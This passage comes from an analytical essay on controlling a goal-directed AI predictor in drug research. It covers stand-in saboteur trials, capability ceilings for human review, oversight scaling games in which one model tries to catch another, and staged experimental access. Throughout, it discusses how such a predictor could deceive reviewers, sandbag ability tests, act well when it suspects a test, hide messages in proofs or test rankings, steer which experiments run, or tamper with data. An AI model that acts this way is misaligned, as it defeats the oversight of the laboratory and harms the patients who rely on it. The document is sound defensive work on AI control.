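Nobody knows which goal a real predictor would have. For a claim about one specified harm, such as liver injury, the laboratory doesn't have to guess. A perfectly skilled stand-in that aimed to cause the harm would do so at least as often as an equally able predictor with any other goal. Actual stand-ins aren't perfectly skilled, though, and one with a different goal may find a method that the first overlooked. The laboratory should therefore test several goals and report the worst result as well as the average. In *AuditBench*, for example, the investigator using ordinary conversation found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to defer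 to mistaken users in only 17.

A predictor might also behave well whenever it suspects a test. Treutlein and colleagues list this as a limitation of their audit, and one of their saboteurs considered in its written reasoning whether its situation was real. This is a serious problem for an audit that tries to establish whether a particular predictor has goals. It matters less for a test of the controls, because the stand-in has instructions to cause harm and will do so even if it knows about the test.

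The reviewers' behaviour matters more in that case. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors to expect sabotage in half of the projects, and people who expect it in one project out of a thousand may look less carefully. So the laboratory should run its trials during ordinary work, without telling reviewers when, and keep bad answers nearly as rare as it expects them to be in practice. This makes each trial slower and more expensive, so a higher rate is a reasonable compromise if the laboratory treats the result as optimistic.

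Finally, a laboratory may tune its controls to the particular stand-ins it tests. If a stand-in gets past the controls by exaggerating the safety of one chemical family, the laboratory might add a rule for that family, repeat the trial and record that the controls worked. Becker and colleagues' students similarly improved most on the targets they had practised. To avoid tuning to the test, one group can use a first set of stand-ins to improve the controls while a separate group prepares new goals and new answers for the final test. If the final test exposes a weakness and the laboratory fixes it, the earlier results do not establish the failure rate of the revised controls, so the laboratory needs another set of stand-ins that the people who made the fix have never seen.

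## Finding the ability at which review stops working

Stand-ins show how well the controls work against opponents that the laboratory can find or build, but a more capable predictor may do better than any of them. The capability ceiling is the level of ability above which checking a predictor's answers no longer keeps harm below the agreed limit. The liver-injury claim assumes a predictor that judges toxicity no better than the best toxicologist. The laboratory needs an estimate of the ceiling to know whether that is the right cutoff.

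### A different ceiling for each kind of answer

Let F(a) be the probability that the controls fail against a goal-directed predictor of ability a. If the laboratory tolerates a failure probability of 0.1, the ceiling is the highest ability at which F(a) is no more than 0.1. A laboratory that tolerates only 0.01 has a lower ceiling, even with the same predictor and reviewers.

The curve also depends on the harm, the format of the answers and the review team. Some invented failure rates for the liver-injury claim show how much the format could matter:

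| Predictor's ability | Number, with a toxicity test before use | Number, with expert review only | Page of explanation, with expert review only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chemist | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Best toxicologist | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Far better than any toxicologist | 2% | 45% | 80% |

With a limit of 10%, expert review is enough for numbers from a predictor as good as the best toxicologist, but it is enough for explanations only if the predictor is at about the level of an average chemist or below. The first column stays low because the predictor's ability doesn't affect the test result. The few failures are compounds that pass the test but still harm people, and a better predictor can find a few more of them.

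Getting a false answer past a toxicologist takes two kinds of ability, knowing the truth about the compound and knowing what the toxicologist will believe. Two predictors with the same score on toxicity questions could differ widely in the second, so the score at which review stops working for one may not apply to the other.

### Arguments that a ceiling exists

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom see no strong reason to think that AI will stop at human-level intelligence, and they point out that an oracle can manipulate the people it talks to. These points suggest that review stops working above some level of ability. The predictor's ability can keep growing while reviewers' ability stays roughly fixed. If each gain lets the predictor find more false answers that look right to reviewers, the failure rate will eventually pass any limit. This argument doesn't show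 at what level that happens, and it fails for any answer format in which extra ability stops helping the predictor find such answers.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) base a mathematical argument on the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether running a program would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world.

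This proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the program is. The harmful program can be a few lines long, so the theorem covers stupid programs as well as clever ones and can't identify an ability at which checking stops working. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety and are confident in them for practical purposes. They think it is unclear whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

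The theorem also rules out only a checker that works for all programs, so someone may still reach a correct verdict on a particular one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes, because each of its layers takes a fixed amount of computation. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs. A predictor that answers in a fixed number of steps fits this description better than an agent, which may run in a loop with no set end.

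In practice, nobody could try them all. There are 2^800, or about 10^241, possible questions of 100 characters at 8 bits each. Melo and colleagues suggest instead passing every output through a judging function and replacing whatever it rejects with a harmless default. They admit that writing this function is the main difficulty. For liver injuries, it would have to predict what chemists will do with an answer and how the compound will then affect patients. In Scientist AI's guardrail, the predictor itself does that job.

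Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking a finite system gives a verdict only on that system at that moment, and that even this check may take an infeasible amount of computing. The paper proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will remain safe after it next modifies itself. A predictor with fixed weights doesn't modify itself. The nearest equivalent is retraining, after which the laboratory needs new evidence anyway.

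Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes a different step, the use of Rice's theorem in the 2021 journal version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper. The theorem covers only properties of what a program outputs for each input. Fox argues that containment also depends on how the program computes, since a program might write a secret into memory and erase it before giving a harmless answer. He concludes that it remains open whether an algorithm can decide containment in general, though he suspects that none can.

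A laboratory does not need to resolve this dispute. It wants to show that the controls on one predictor fail at most one time in ten, and repeated trials can support that claim without a proof covering every input. The laboratory can also measure how quickly the failure rate rises with ability.

### Measuring oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini. They gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. With Guard rating E_G and Houdini rating E_H, the Guard wins with probability

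1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, and one time in 11 against an opponent rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

They expected three stages in each role. A model that is too weak to play at all gains nothing from being slightly cleverer. Above some threshold, its rating rises with general ability. Eventually it may level off, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw however intelligent they are. A simple counting game showed all three stages. The four oversight games gave varied results:

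| Game | Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success against a system 400 points more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret opponent through discussion | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
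| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The last column is an extrapolation from straight lines fitted to the ratings, and it assumes that nothing levels off. Here the 400 points refer to general ability, so the formula above doesn't give these figures directly. The result for Debate is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The models were also told to deceive, and another AI model decided who had won each wargame. In Backdoor Code, the more capable models were more likely to produce a working flaw but no better at hiding one. A drug laboratory shouldn't take any of these percentages as its own odds.

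The two slopes, which measure how much the reviewers and the predictor each gain from extra ability, are more useful to a laboratory. Review holds up best in a format where the reviewers start with an advantage and have the steeper slope. A laboratory could measure this separately for numbers, templates and full explanations, and prefer the format with the most favourable slopes.

Engels and colleagues also study chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the trusted model, and one point of general ability adds one point to either role. If a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, a single direct check succeeds 50% of the time and two half-steps succeed 0.76² ≈ 58% of the time. If the Guard has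 no such advantage, the direct check succeeds 9% of the time and the two half-steps 0.24² ≈ 6%. So using last year's predictor to check this year's may make oversight less reliable unless checking is already much easier than deceiving.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a later study that does not use role-play. Fifteen models solved 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judged samples of one another's solutions. The checkers rejected a substantially smaller share of wrong answers when the solver was stronger. Making the checker stronger helped steadily on problems of medium difficulty but made little difference on easy ones. In some cases GPT-4o was no more useful as a checker than a much smaller model.

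These were ordinary mistakes, and a stronger solver makes fewer of them. Suppose a weak solver is wrong 40% of the time and the checker catches 80% of its errors, so 8% of its answers are uncaught errors. If a stronger solver is wrong 10% of the time and the checker catches only 40% of its errors, uncaught errors fall to 6% of answers, and users are still better off. With a goal-directed predictor, users can't rely on fewer errors to make up for weaker checking, because the number of deliberate false answers depends on its goal and needn't fall as it becomes more able, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

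Reviewers sometimes fail because they don't know what to check, even though they are able to check it. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a task where a 20-line program could detect the leak perfectly. In the easiest condition the models averaged 60.9%, against 50% for guessing. The study found no sign that more capable models did better, though with nine models it could have detected only a large effect. Once the instructions specified what to compare, the same models scored almost 100%. A laboratory whose reviewers are failing should therefore try giving them a specific check before it concludes that the predictor is too capable for them to review.

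### Keeping reviewers from getting worse

Review can stop working at a lower level of ability even if the predictor stays the same, because reviewers may lose skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that relies on an automated checker and decides how much practice to give its staff. In the simulation, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works, but the organisation then stops giving staff routine practice. If the better checker fails, staff at first detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% when the worse checker fails. The closest real evidence the paper cites is a study of colonoscopies done without AI. After doctors had begun using AI in other procedures, the share of these colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the study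 can't establish that lost skill was the cause.

A laboratory that uses an AI reviewer therefore has two ceilings, one with the reviewer and a lower one without it. It can keep the lower ceiling from falling further by having toxicologists review some answers unaided every week. Nuclear regulation in the United States similarly requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence.

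More review can also backfire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as cases pile up and starts to approve them without much thought. In that model, sending every case to the reviewer lets more danger through than sending a well-chosen share of them. The result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and nobody has yet fitted the model to real reviewers.

### Answers that a machine can check

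The most reliable way to keep review working at higher levels of ability is to ask for answers that can be checked without relying on a reviewer's judgement. The clearest example is a formal proof, which spells out every step in a language that a program such as Lean can check. The program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even a superhuman author can't make the program accept an invalid step, so the author's aims don't affect whether the theorem is true.

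In 2026, AI systems produced several such proofs of major results, which people can accept without trusting the models that wrote them. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long any program must take to solve a certain logic problem. Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the AI supplied a proof that Lean had checked. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both came with Lean versions.

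As with proofs about software, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, since a theorem that takes thousands of lines to prove may take only a few to state, though its definitions need careful checking. A goal-directed predictor can still withhold a proof it could have found, or hide a message in its choice of steps. A laboratory can deal with hidden messages by releasing only the statement and the checker's result.

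A correct proof can fail to show its readers why the theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more than a thousand cases when they first proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, and some mathematicians complained that the proof gave them no insight. This matters for safety when people want to do more than use the theorem. If they ask the predictor to explain the idea behind the proof, the explanation is ordinary prose, so the ceiling for prose applies. They can also work from the proof itself.

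Most of what a laboratory wants from a predictor has no such check. A drug target is a molecule in the body, often a protein, that a drug is meant to act on. If the predictor proposes one, the laboratory can soon find out whether a compound binds it. But it may take ten years of trials to learn whether acting on the target helps patients, and a predictor with the goal of wasting those years could propose useless targets that pass every early test.

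Policy forecasts are harder to check. If a government asks how a new tax would affect employment and then introduces the tax, it never sees what would have happened without it. Even if the forecast proves accurate, the government learns little about whether the alternative would have been better. A calibration check over many forecasts could also easily miss a single lie in a forecast that decides an election.

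Experimental designs are only partly checkable. A program can calculate whether a design has enough subjects to detect an effect of a given size, and a reviewer can check the controls and the randomisation. Once the experiment is done, the results come from nature, not the predictor. But no program can tell whether the predictor avoided a more informative experiment, so a laboratory could gather only valid results and still be investigating the wrong questions.

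In each case, the laboratory can separate the part that a machine or a quick test can verify from the part that needs judgement. It can then accept the verifiable part from a predictor of almost any ability, and apply the ability ceiling only to the rest.

### Setting a working limit

Suppose the laboratory trains four stand-ins of increasing ability to get a toxic compound approved, and scores their ability on toxicity questions it has already settled. It runs 400 complete trials with each:

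| Ability score | Control failures in 400 trials | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 4 | 1% |
| 300 | 8 | 2% |
| 400 | 16 | 4% |

In the Elo formula, the log-odds of success change linearly with the rating gap, so a straight line through the log-odds of failure is a natural first guess. That line reaches the 10% limit at a score of about 540. Allowing for chance in the trials, with 95% confidence, lowers the estimate to about 460.

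That margin covers only sampling error. The line may also bend, as Engels and colleagues' first stage shows. If every stand-in tested is too weak to deceive the reviewers, the curve would look flat and reassuring, but it might rise steeply just above the strongest one. It would therefore be sensible for the laboratory to stay close to the tested range, perhaps by setting its limit at 425 and raising it only after testing a stronger stand-in.

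A predictor could also deliberately do badly on the questions, which would make it seem further below the limit than it is. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had great difficulty telling which models were hiding their ability. The laboratory should therefore compare the ability score with evidence the predictor can't control, such as how much computing power went into training it and how well similar models perform. If a new version used ten times the computing power and scores no better, the laboratory should find out why before relying on the score.

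Detection rates have a similar weakness, because reviewers who become more suspicious catch more false answers without becoming any better at recognising them. Gan and Gan recommend a measure from signal detection theory that corrects for this:

d′ = z(share of false answers caught) − z(share of good answers rejected)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Reviewers who catch 50% of false answers and reject 5% of good ones have a d′ of 1.64. Reviewers who catch 79% and reject 20% have about the same d′, so they catch more false answers only because they are more suspicious of all answers. To catch 90% while rejecting 5%, reviewers would need a d′ of 2.93. With 100 false and 100 good answers, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for reviewers who catch 50% and reject 5%, so a difference in d′ of less than about 0.7 between two ability levels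 could easily be due to chance.

The laboratory should write down which result will halt deployment before it sees any results, because afterwards chemists who depend on the predictor will find reasons to make an exception. Suppose the laboratory plants 40 false answers among real ones each month, and reviewers normally catch 30% of them. It could decide to halt deployment if they catch five or fewer in a month. If reviewers still catch 30% on average, this will happen by chance in fewer than 1% of months, or about once in ten years. If their average has fallen to 10%, the probability of halting in the first month is 79%. If the rule instead required three such months in a row, the probability of halting by the third month would be only about 50%.

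If reviewers can no longer judge the predictor's explanations, the laboratory can stop releasing them without switching the predictor off. It can continue to release numbers that a toxicity test will check before use. People are more willing to apply the halting rule if it includes this fallback.

Every new version runs the risk again. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life. If each release of a goal-directed predictor independently had a 10% chance of getting past the controls, the chance of avoiding every failure would drop to one half after

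ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 releases

With four releases a year, that takes about 20 months. So a limit that is acceptable for one version may be too generous for a laboratory that updates its predictor this often.

Some AI companies have published related thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, and committed the company to pause training more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) ruled out deploying a model whose risk remained high after safeguards. These thresholds concern what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For a predictor, the laboratory also needs a limit based on how well its reviewers detect false answers, which it can learn only by testing the reviewers.

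## Deciding whether to grant experimental access

When reviewers can no longer judge an answer directly, they can often still test it, and the predictor may be able to identify the most informative test. A laboratory may therefore want to use the predictor to help choose experiments, and later to let machines run them without waiting for a person. Each step makes the predictor more useful but removes a condition the controls relied on.

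### What a predictor loses without experiments

A predictor trained on a fixed dataset learns only from observations that people chose to make. Suppose a compound has killed liver cells, and two theories explain this equally well. Either the compound itself is toxic, or liver enzymes turn it into a toxic fragment. In the second case, chemists might make the compound safe by changing the part that the enzymes attack. But they can't determine from the existing data which theory is right if nobody has run an experiment that separates the two.

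The laboratory could repeat the cell test at a lower dose, or it could block the enzymes before adding the compound. The theories give these chances that the cells die:

| Test | If the compound is toxic | If the fragment is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower dose | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Enzymes blocked | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The expected information gain of a test is the average amount by which its result reduces uncertainty about the theories. It equals the uncertainty about the result beforehand, minus the average uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the right theory. For a result with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

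H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With each theory at 0.5, the cells die with probability 0.85 in the first test and 0.5 in the second. The gains are:

- Lower dose: H(0.85) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.8)] = 0.6098 − 0.5955 ≈ 0.014 bits
- Enzymes blocked: H(0.5) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.1)] = 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.531 bits

The laboratory would have to repeat the first test at least 37 times to expect as much information as it gets from running the second test once.

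The Scientist AI plan already includes this calculation. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator that suggests experiments more often when they should yield more information. The system learns to estimate this information gain by running simulations in which it picks an experiment, then a theory, then a result that the theory predicts. People would run the real experiments, so the predictor can identify the better test without operating any equipment. A laboratory that doesn't use the predictor this way loses its help in choosing tests, and withholding results from the predictor also prevents it from using them to help choose the next test.

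### What AI-directed laboratories had achieved by late 2026

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how the model searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The model designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Robots prepared and incubated the mixtures and measured how much protein each produced. The model then used the results to design the next round.

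OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that after six rounds in six months, the cost of one test protein had fallen from a published benchmark of $698 per gram to $422, and the yield was 27% higher. The paper gives two totals for the work, 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates and about 36,000 on 580. People wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought new ones that the model suggested. They also improved the cell extract and the DNA that went into every mixture, so the gains weren't all due to the model. The paper notes that nobody has yet shown that the gains extend to other proteins.

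A second system, AutoDNA, came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and appeared in *Nature* in November 2026. Several AI agents divide up a request, search the literature, write code for the instruments and revise the plan after each result. In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in 78 strands of DNA and recovered it exactly, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). The run took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations on equipment including more than 20 types of instrument. People mainly cleared waste and refilled supplies. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, adds that people had built and configured the laboratory, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals.

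OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project in which people kept more control. GPT-5.4 and a partner company's system generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four to test. One of the four led to 10,080 automated reactions and raised the average yield of a reaction used in drug research from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated the reaction by hand on 14 pairs of starting materials, the yield improved for 11.

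All these systems worked on narrow problems with equipment that people had chosen. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that even a system that starts without data can search only among the interventions its laboratory makes available. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) calls the evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

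These systems are agents, so their success is weak evidence of how safe it would be to connect a predictor to a laboratory. But a company with a restricted predictor has to compete with them.

### How access changes the control problem

Choosing an experiment is a form of action even when a person carries it out, because the choice determines what people learn. If the predictor's goal were to get the compound dropped, it could recommend the lower-dose test. The results would all be genuine, but the cells would probably die, the chemists would probably give up, and nobody would find out that a small change to the molecule might have saved the compound. The earlier checks on the predictor depended on people choosing which of its answers to test, which is no longer the case if the predictor chooses the tests.

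Experimental results also give the predictor a form of memory. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that one would turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into the next question. A predictor that sees the result of a test it recommended can adjust its plan. The laboratory can make this harder by mixing those results with results from tests that people chose, and by leaving out who proposed each test. Retraining the predictor on the results would also break the rule of consequence-invariance, which would weaken the argument that it has no goals.

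Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with the source of its information. They suggest telling it to reason as if its own computations were outside the experiment, but this instruction helps only if the predictor has no goals. In case it does have goals, control requires instruments that send their readings straight to a record that neither the predictor nor its scaffold can change.

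The last difficulty is speed. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo told Scientific American (*AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*) that the model could analyse the data and propose new experiments in the time a person takes to get coffee and log in. AutoDNA's long run averaged one operation every 64 seconds for more than eight days, too fast for anyone to think seriously about each one. But 480 plates in six months is fewer than three a day, and a chemist could check that many designs before the robots started. So it makes more sense to review whole batches than individual operations.

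### Steps between no access and full access

Access can grow in stages, and each stage removes a different guarantee:

| Step | What happens | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked suggestions | The predictor ranks possible tests and people decide | People choose the evidence independently of the predictor |
| Human-run experiments | People run the chosen tests and return the results | The predictor has no memory of earlier answers |
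| Pre-approved list | Machines run any listed test without asking | Something other than the answer can stop each action |
| Automated runs with limits | Machines run any design within limits on spending and hazard | Someone has approved every possible action in advance |

When the predictor is used to rank suggested tests, it can supply the probability of each result under each theory, and ordinary code in the scaffold can calculate the information gain. Chemists can then check the probabilities against past tests. They should also add their own tests to the list, because a predictor that is hiding something can leave out the most revealing one. A full ranking of 40 tests could carry up to log₂(40!) ≈ 159 bits of hidden information, while naming only the best test could carry at most about 5.3 bits. The laboratory should also run some tests at random, so that the predictor doesn't select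 all the evidence.

*一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026) describes human-run experiments in Haozhe Wang's materials laboratory at Duke University. An AI system used published papers and information about the laboratory's equipment to choose the conditions for growing a thin semiconductor. A student had expected months of trial and error, but the material grew on the first attempt. Wang says this isn't a fully closed loop, because people still matter a great deal. In a drug laboratory where people still run the experiments, a person can refuse to run a strange one, but only if they have time to ask why the predictor proposed it.

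A pre-approved list offers the same protection as a short list of permitted answers, as long as people can read every entry. Ginkgo's robots accepted any mixture that met written rules about ingredients, volumes and controls. With no limit on total volume, twenty ingredients with ten permitted volumes each would allow 10²⁰ mixtures, so people can approve the rules but can't approve each mixture individually.

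Rules can also have gaps. Smith and colleagues found two flawed plates among the 480 they ran. In one, the model had changed a required volume to make room for other ingredients, and the mixtures exceeded the permitted total. The rules didn't prevent this until the team added a check. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well. Both flaws were apparently accidental and did no harm, but a goal-directed predictor could look for similar gaps.

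Some laboratories may prefer an intermediate arrangement in which automation stops at fixed points for a person's approval. *BaseCamp* (2026) does this for processing DNA sequencing data. It automates decisions in an established procedure and leaves hypotheses, experimental design and scientific conclusions to people. This is easier to control because good practice already defines correct operation.

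Spending limits on automated runs are simple to enforce. If code outside the predictor allows at most $2,000 a day and a person checks once a week, the predictor can waste at most $14,000 before anyone looks. Hazard limits are much harder to enforce, because two permitted ingredients may be dangerous together. AutoDNA runs its code in a simulation first, and in one case this caught an instruction to read a sample before it was in the instrument. A simulation like this finds operating mistakes, but it doesn't establish that the product is harmless. Turner makes the same distinction between operational safety and biosecurity.

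Full access goes beyond these steps by letting the scaffold buy materials, write new protocols and choose its own projects on the predictor's advice. The predictor and scaffold together would then be an agent, and the laboratory would need a safety case for one.

### The pressure to remove restrictions

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that restrictions like these won't last, partly for economic reasons. Customers want results more than advice, and as AI gets faster, human approval of each step accounts for more of the delay. If approval takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, so a rival that drops approval wins. *Aren't AIs just tools?* similarly explains that companies make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

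Agents should also be better at predicting. A system that chooses its own data can concentrate on what it doesn't know, and Branwen cites experimental designs that gain 50% or more over dividing the effort evenly. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by not acting, so with enough experience it should never do worse.

That last step is sound as a claim about ability, but it leaves out what it takes to find out whether the agent is trustworthy. Several of Branwen's examples also don't require access to the world. A system in an isolated cluster can still choose which stored data to study or how long to think about a question.

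The Ginkgo project shows this pressure in practice. After three rounds, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, a rival group's paper and much more information about the experiments. Performance jumped, but the team had improved the cell extract and DNA at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the wider access contributed. A commercial laboratory would be unlikely to remove that access to measure its effect.

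The predictor's advice can also create pressure to grant access. *Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, because it is one of its owner's most effective resources. It could do this without having a hidden goal. A laboratory therefore shouldn't let the predictor estimate the benefit of its own access.

One reply to Branwen is that regulation can hold back every competitor at once. Branwen concedes that law and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there". The reply is most convincing where regulation already exists, as in drug development, where companies have to supply safety data before a trial however they found the compound, so a rival with an autonomous laboratory can't skip that stage.

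Bengio and colleagues reply that most research concerns one field, so narrow systems may be enough for now. They suggest using a more general predictor to train specialised ones that know only about the relevant science. A toxicity predictor that knows little about people or companies would have more trouble manipulating them. But a narrow system may miss a useful idea from another field, and the general predictor that trains it could pass on its errors or goals.

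The most persuasive reply, at least for drug research, is that customers pay for answers they can trust. Checking takes up much of the time, and faster suggestions don't make the checking faster. If each plate incubates for 20 hours, an hour of human review is less than 5% of the cycle. In high-speed trading, one of Branwen's examples, the same hour would be ruinous. People chose the proposals in OpenAI's chemistry project, which still went from the first prompt to expert review in three months, though nobody ran it without people for comparison.

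### What the restrictions cost altogether

Withholding experimental access slows a project more when quick experiments make up more of the work. Suppose an autonomous laboratory completes one cycle of design and testing a day, while people who run the tests themselves take three days. A search that needs 30 cycles then takes 30 days with the autonomous laboratory and 90 days without it. Two extra months matter little in a ten-year drug programme, where they add less than 2%. But for a company that sells improved protein mixtures, the search is most of the work, and a rival with an autonomous laboratory would finish it three times as fast.

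Delay adds to the losses from the other controls, which come mainly from refusals, false alarms and forbidden questions. These losses overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. They are probably tolerable for most established drug programmes, but may be too great where the value depends on acting quickly or on answers that nobody can check.

The comparison also depends on what the laboratory would use instead of the predictor. A restricted predictor may be far less useful than an unrestricted agent but still far better than no AI. If the laboratory couldn't justify using the agent, it should compare the predictor with its chemists working alone.

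### A ledger for each increase in access

The laboratory should decide on one step at a time and write down the case for it beforehand. Suppose it already uses ranked suggestions, and its controls fail 8% of the time against a goal-directed predictor. It puts the chance that the predictor has goals at 0.05 and tolerates a total risk of 0.005. With invented figures, the ledger for the next two steps might read:

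| Entry | Human-run experiments, with results returned | Machine runs from a pre-approved list |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 30 cycles instead of 60, which saves 90 days | One day per cycle instead of three, which saves 60 more |
| Chance that controls fail | Rises from 0.08 to 0.10 | Rises from 0.10 to 0.14 |
| Total risk | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007 |
| Evidence required | Stand-in trials in which the stand-in sees the results | New stand-in trials, and two chemists who have read the whole list |
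| Withdraw access if | Recommended tests reveal less than randomly chosen ones | Any run falls outside the list, or any result has no instrument record |

The first step saves more time and stays within the limit, so the laboratory can take it if the trials support the estimate. The second exceeds the limit, so the laboratory could refuse it or add a control, such as a toxicity test that people choose and run before any compound enters a trial. The second step would then be acceptable if the laboratory showed, with fresh stand-in trials, that the control brought the chance of failure back to 0.10.

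People who don't depend on the projects should estimate the benefit of experimental access from a comparison on past projects. A predictor's score on written questions isn't enough to establish that benefit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study in which success at answering questions about a field didn't reliably carry over to competence in the laboratory.

Access should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, unless someone reviews the evidence and renews it. Otherwise, anyone who wants to withdraw it has to persuade colleagues whose work now depends on it. Withdrawal must be practical too. If nobody on the staff remembers how to run the liver-cell test by hand, taking the robots away would stop the research, and managers would find reasons not to. The laboratory can prevent this by having people run a few of the tests by hand every month,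 and by practising a return to the previous step before it has to make one.
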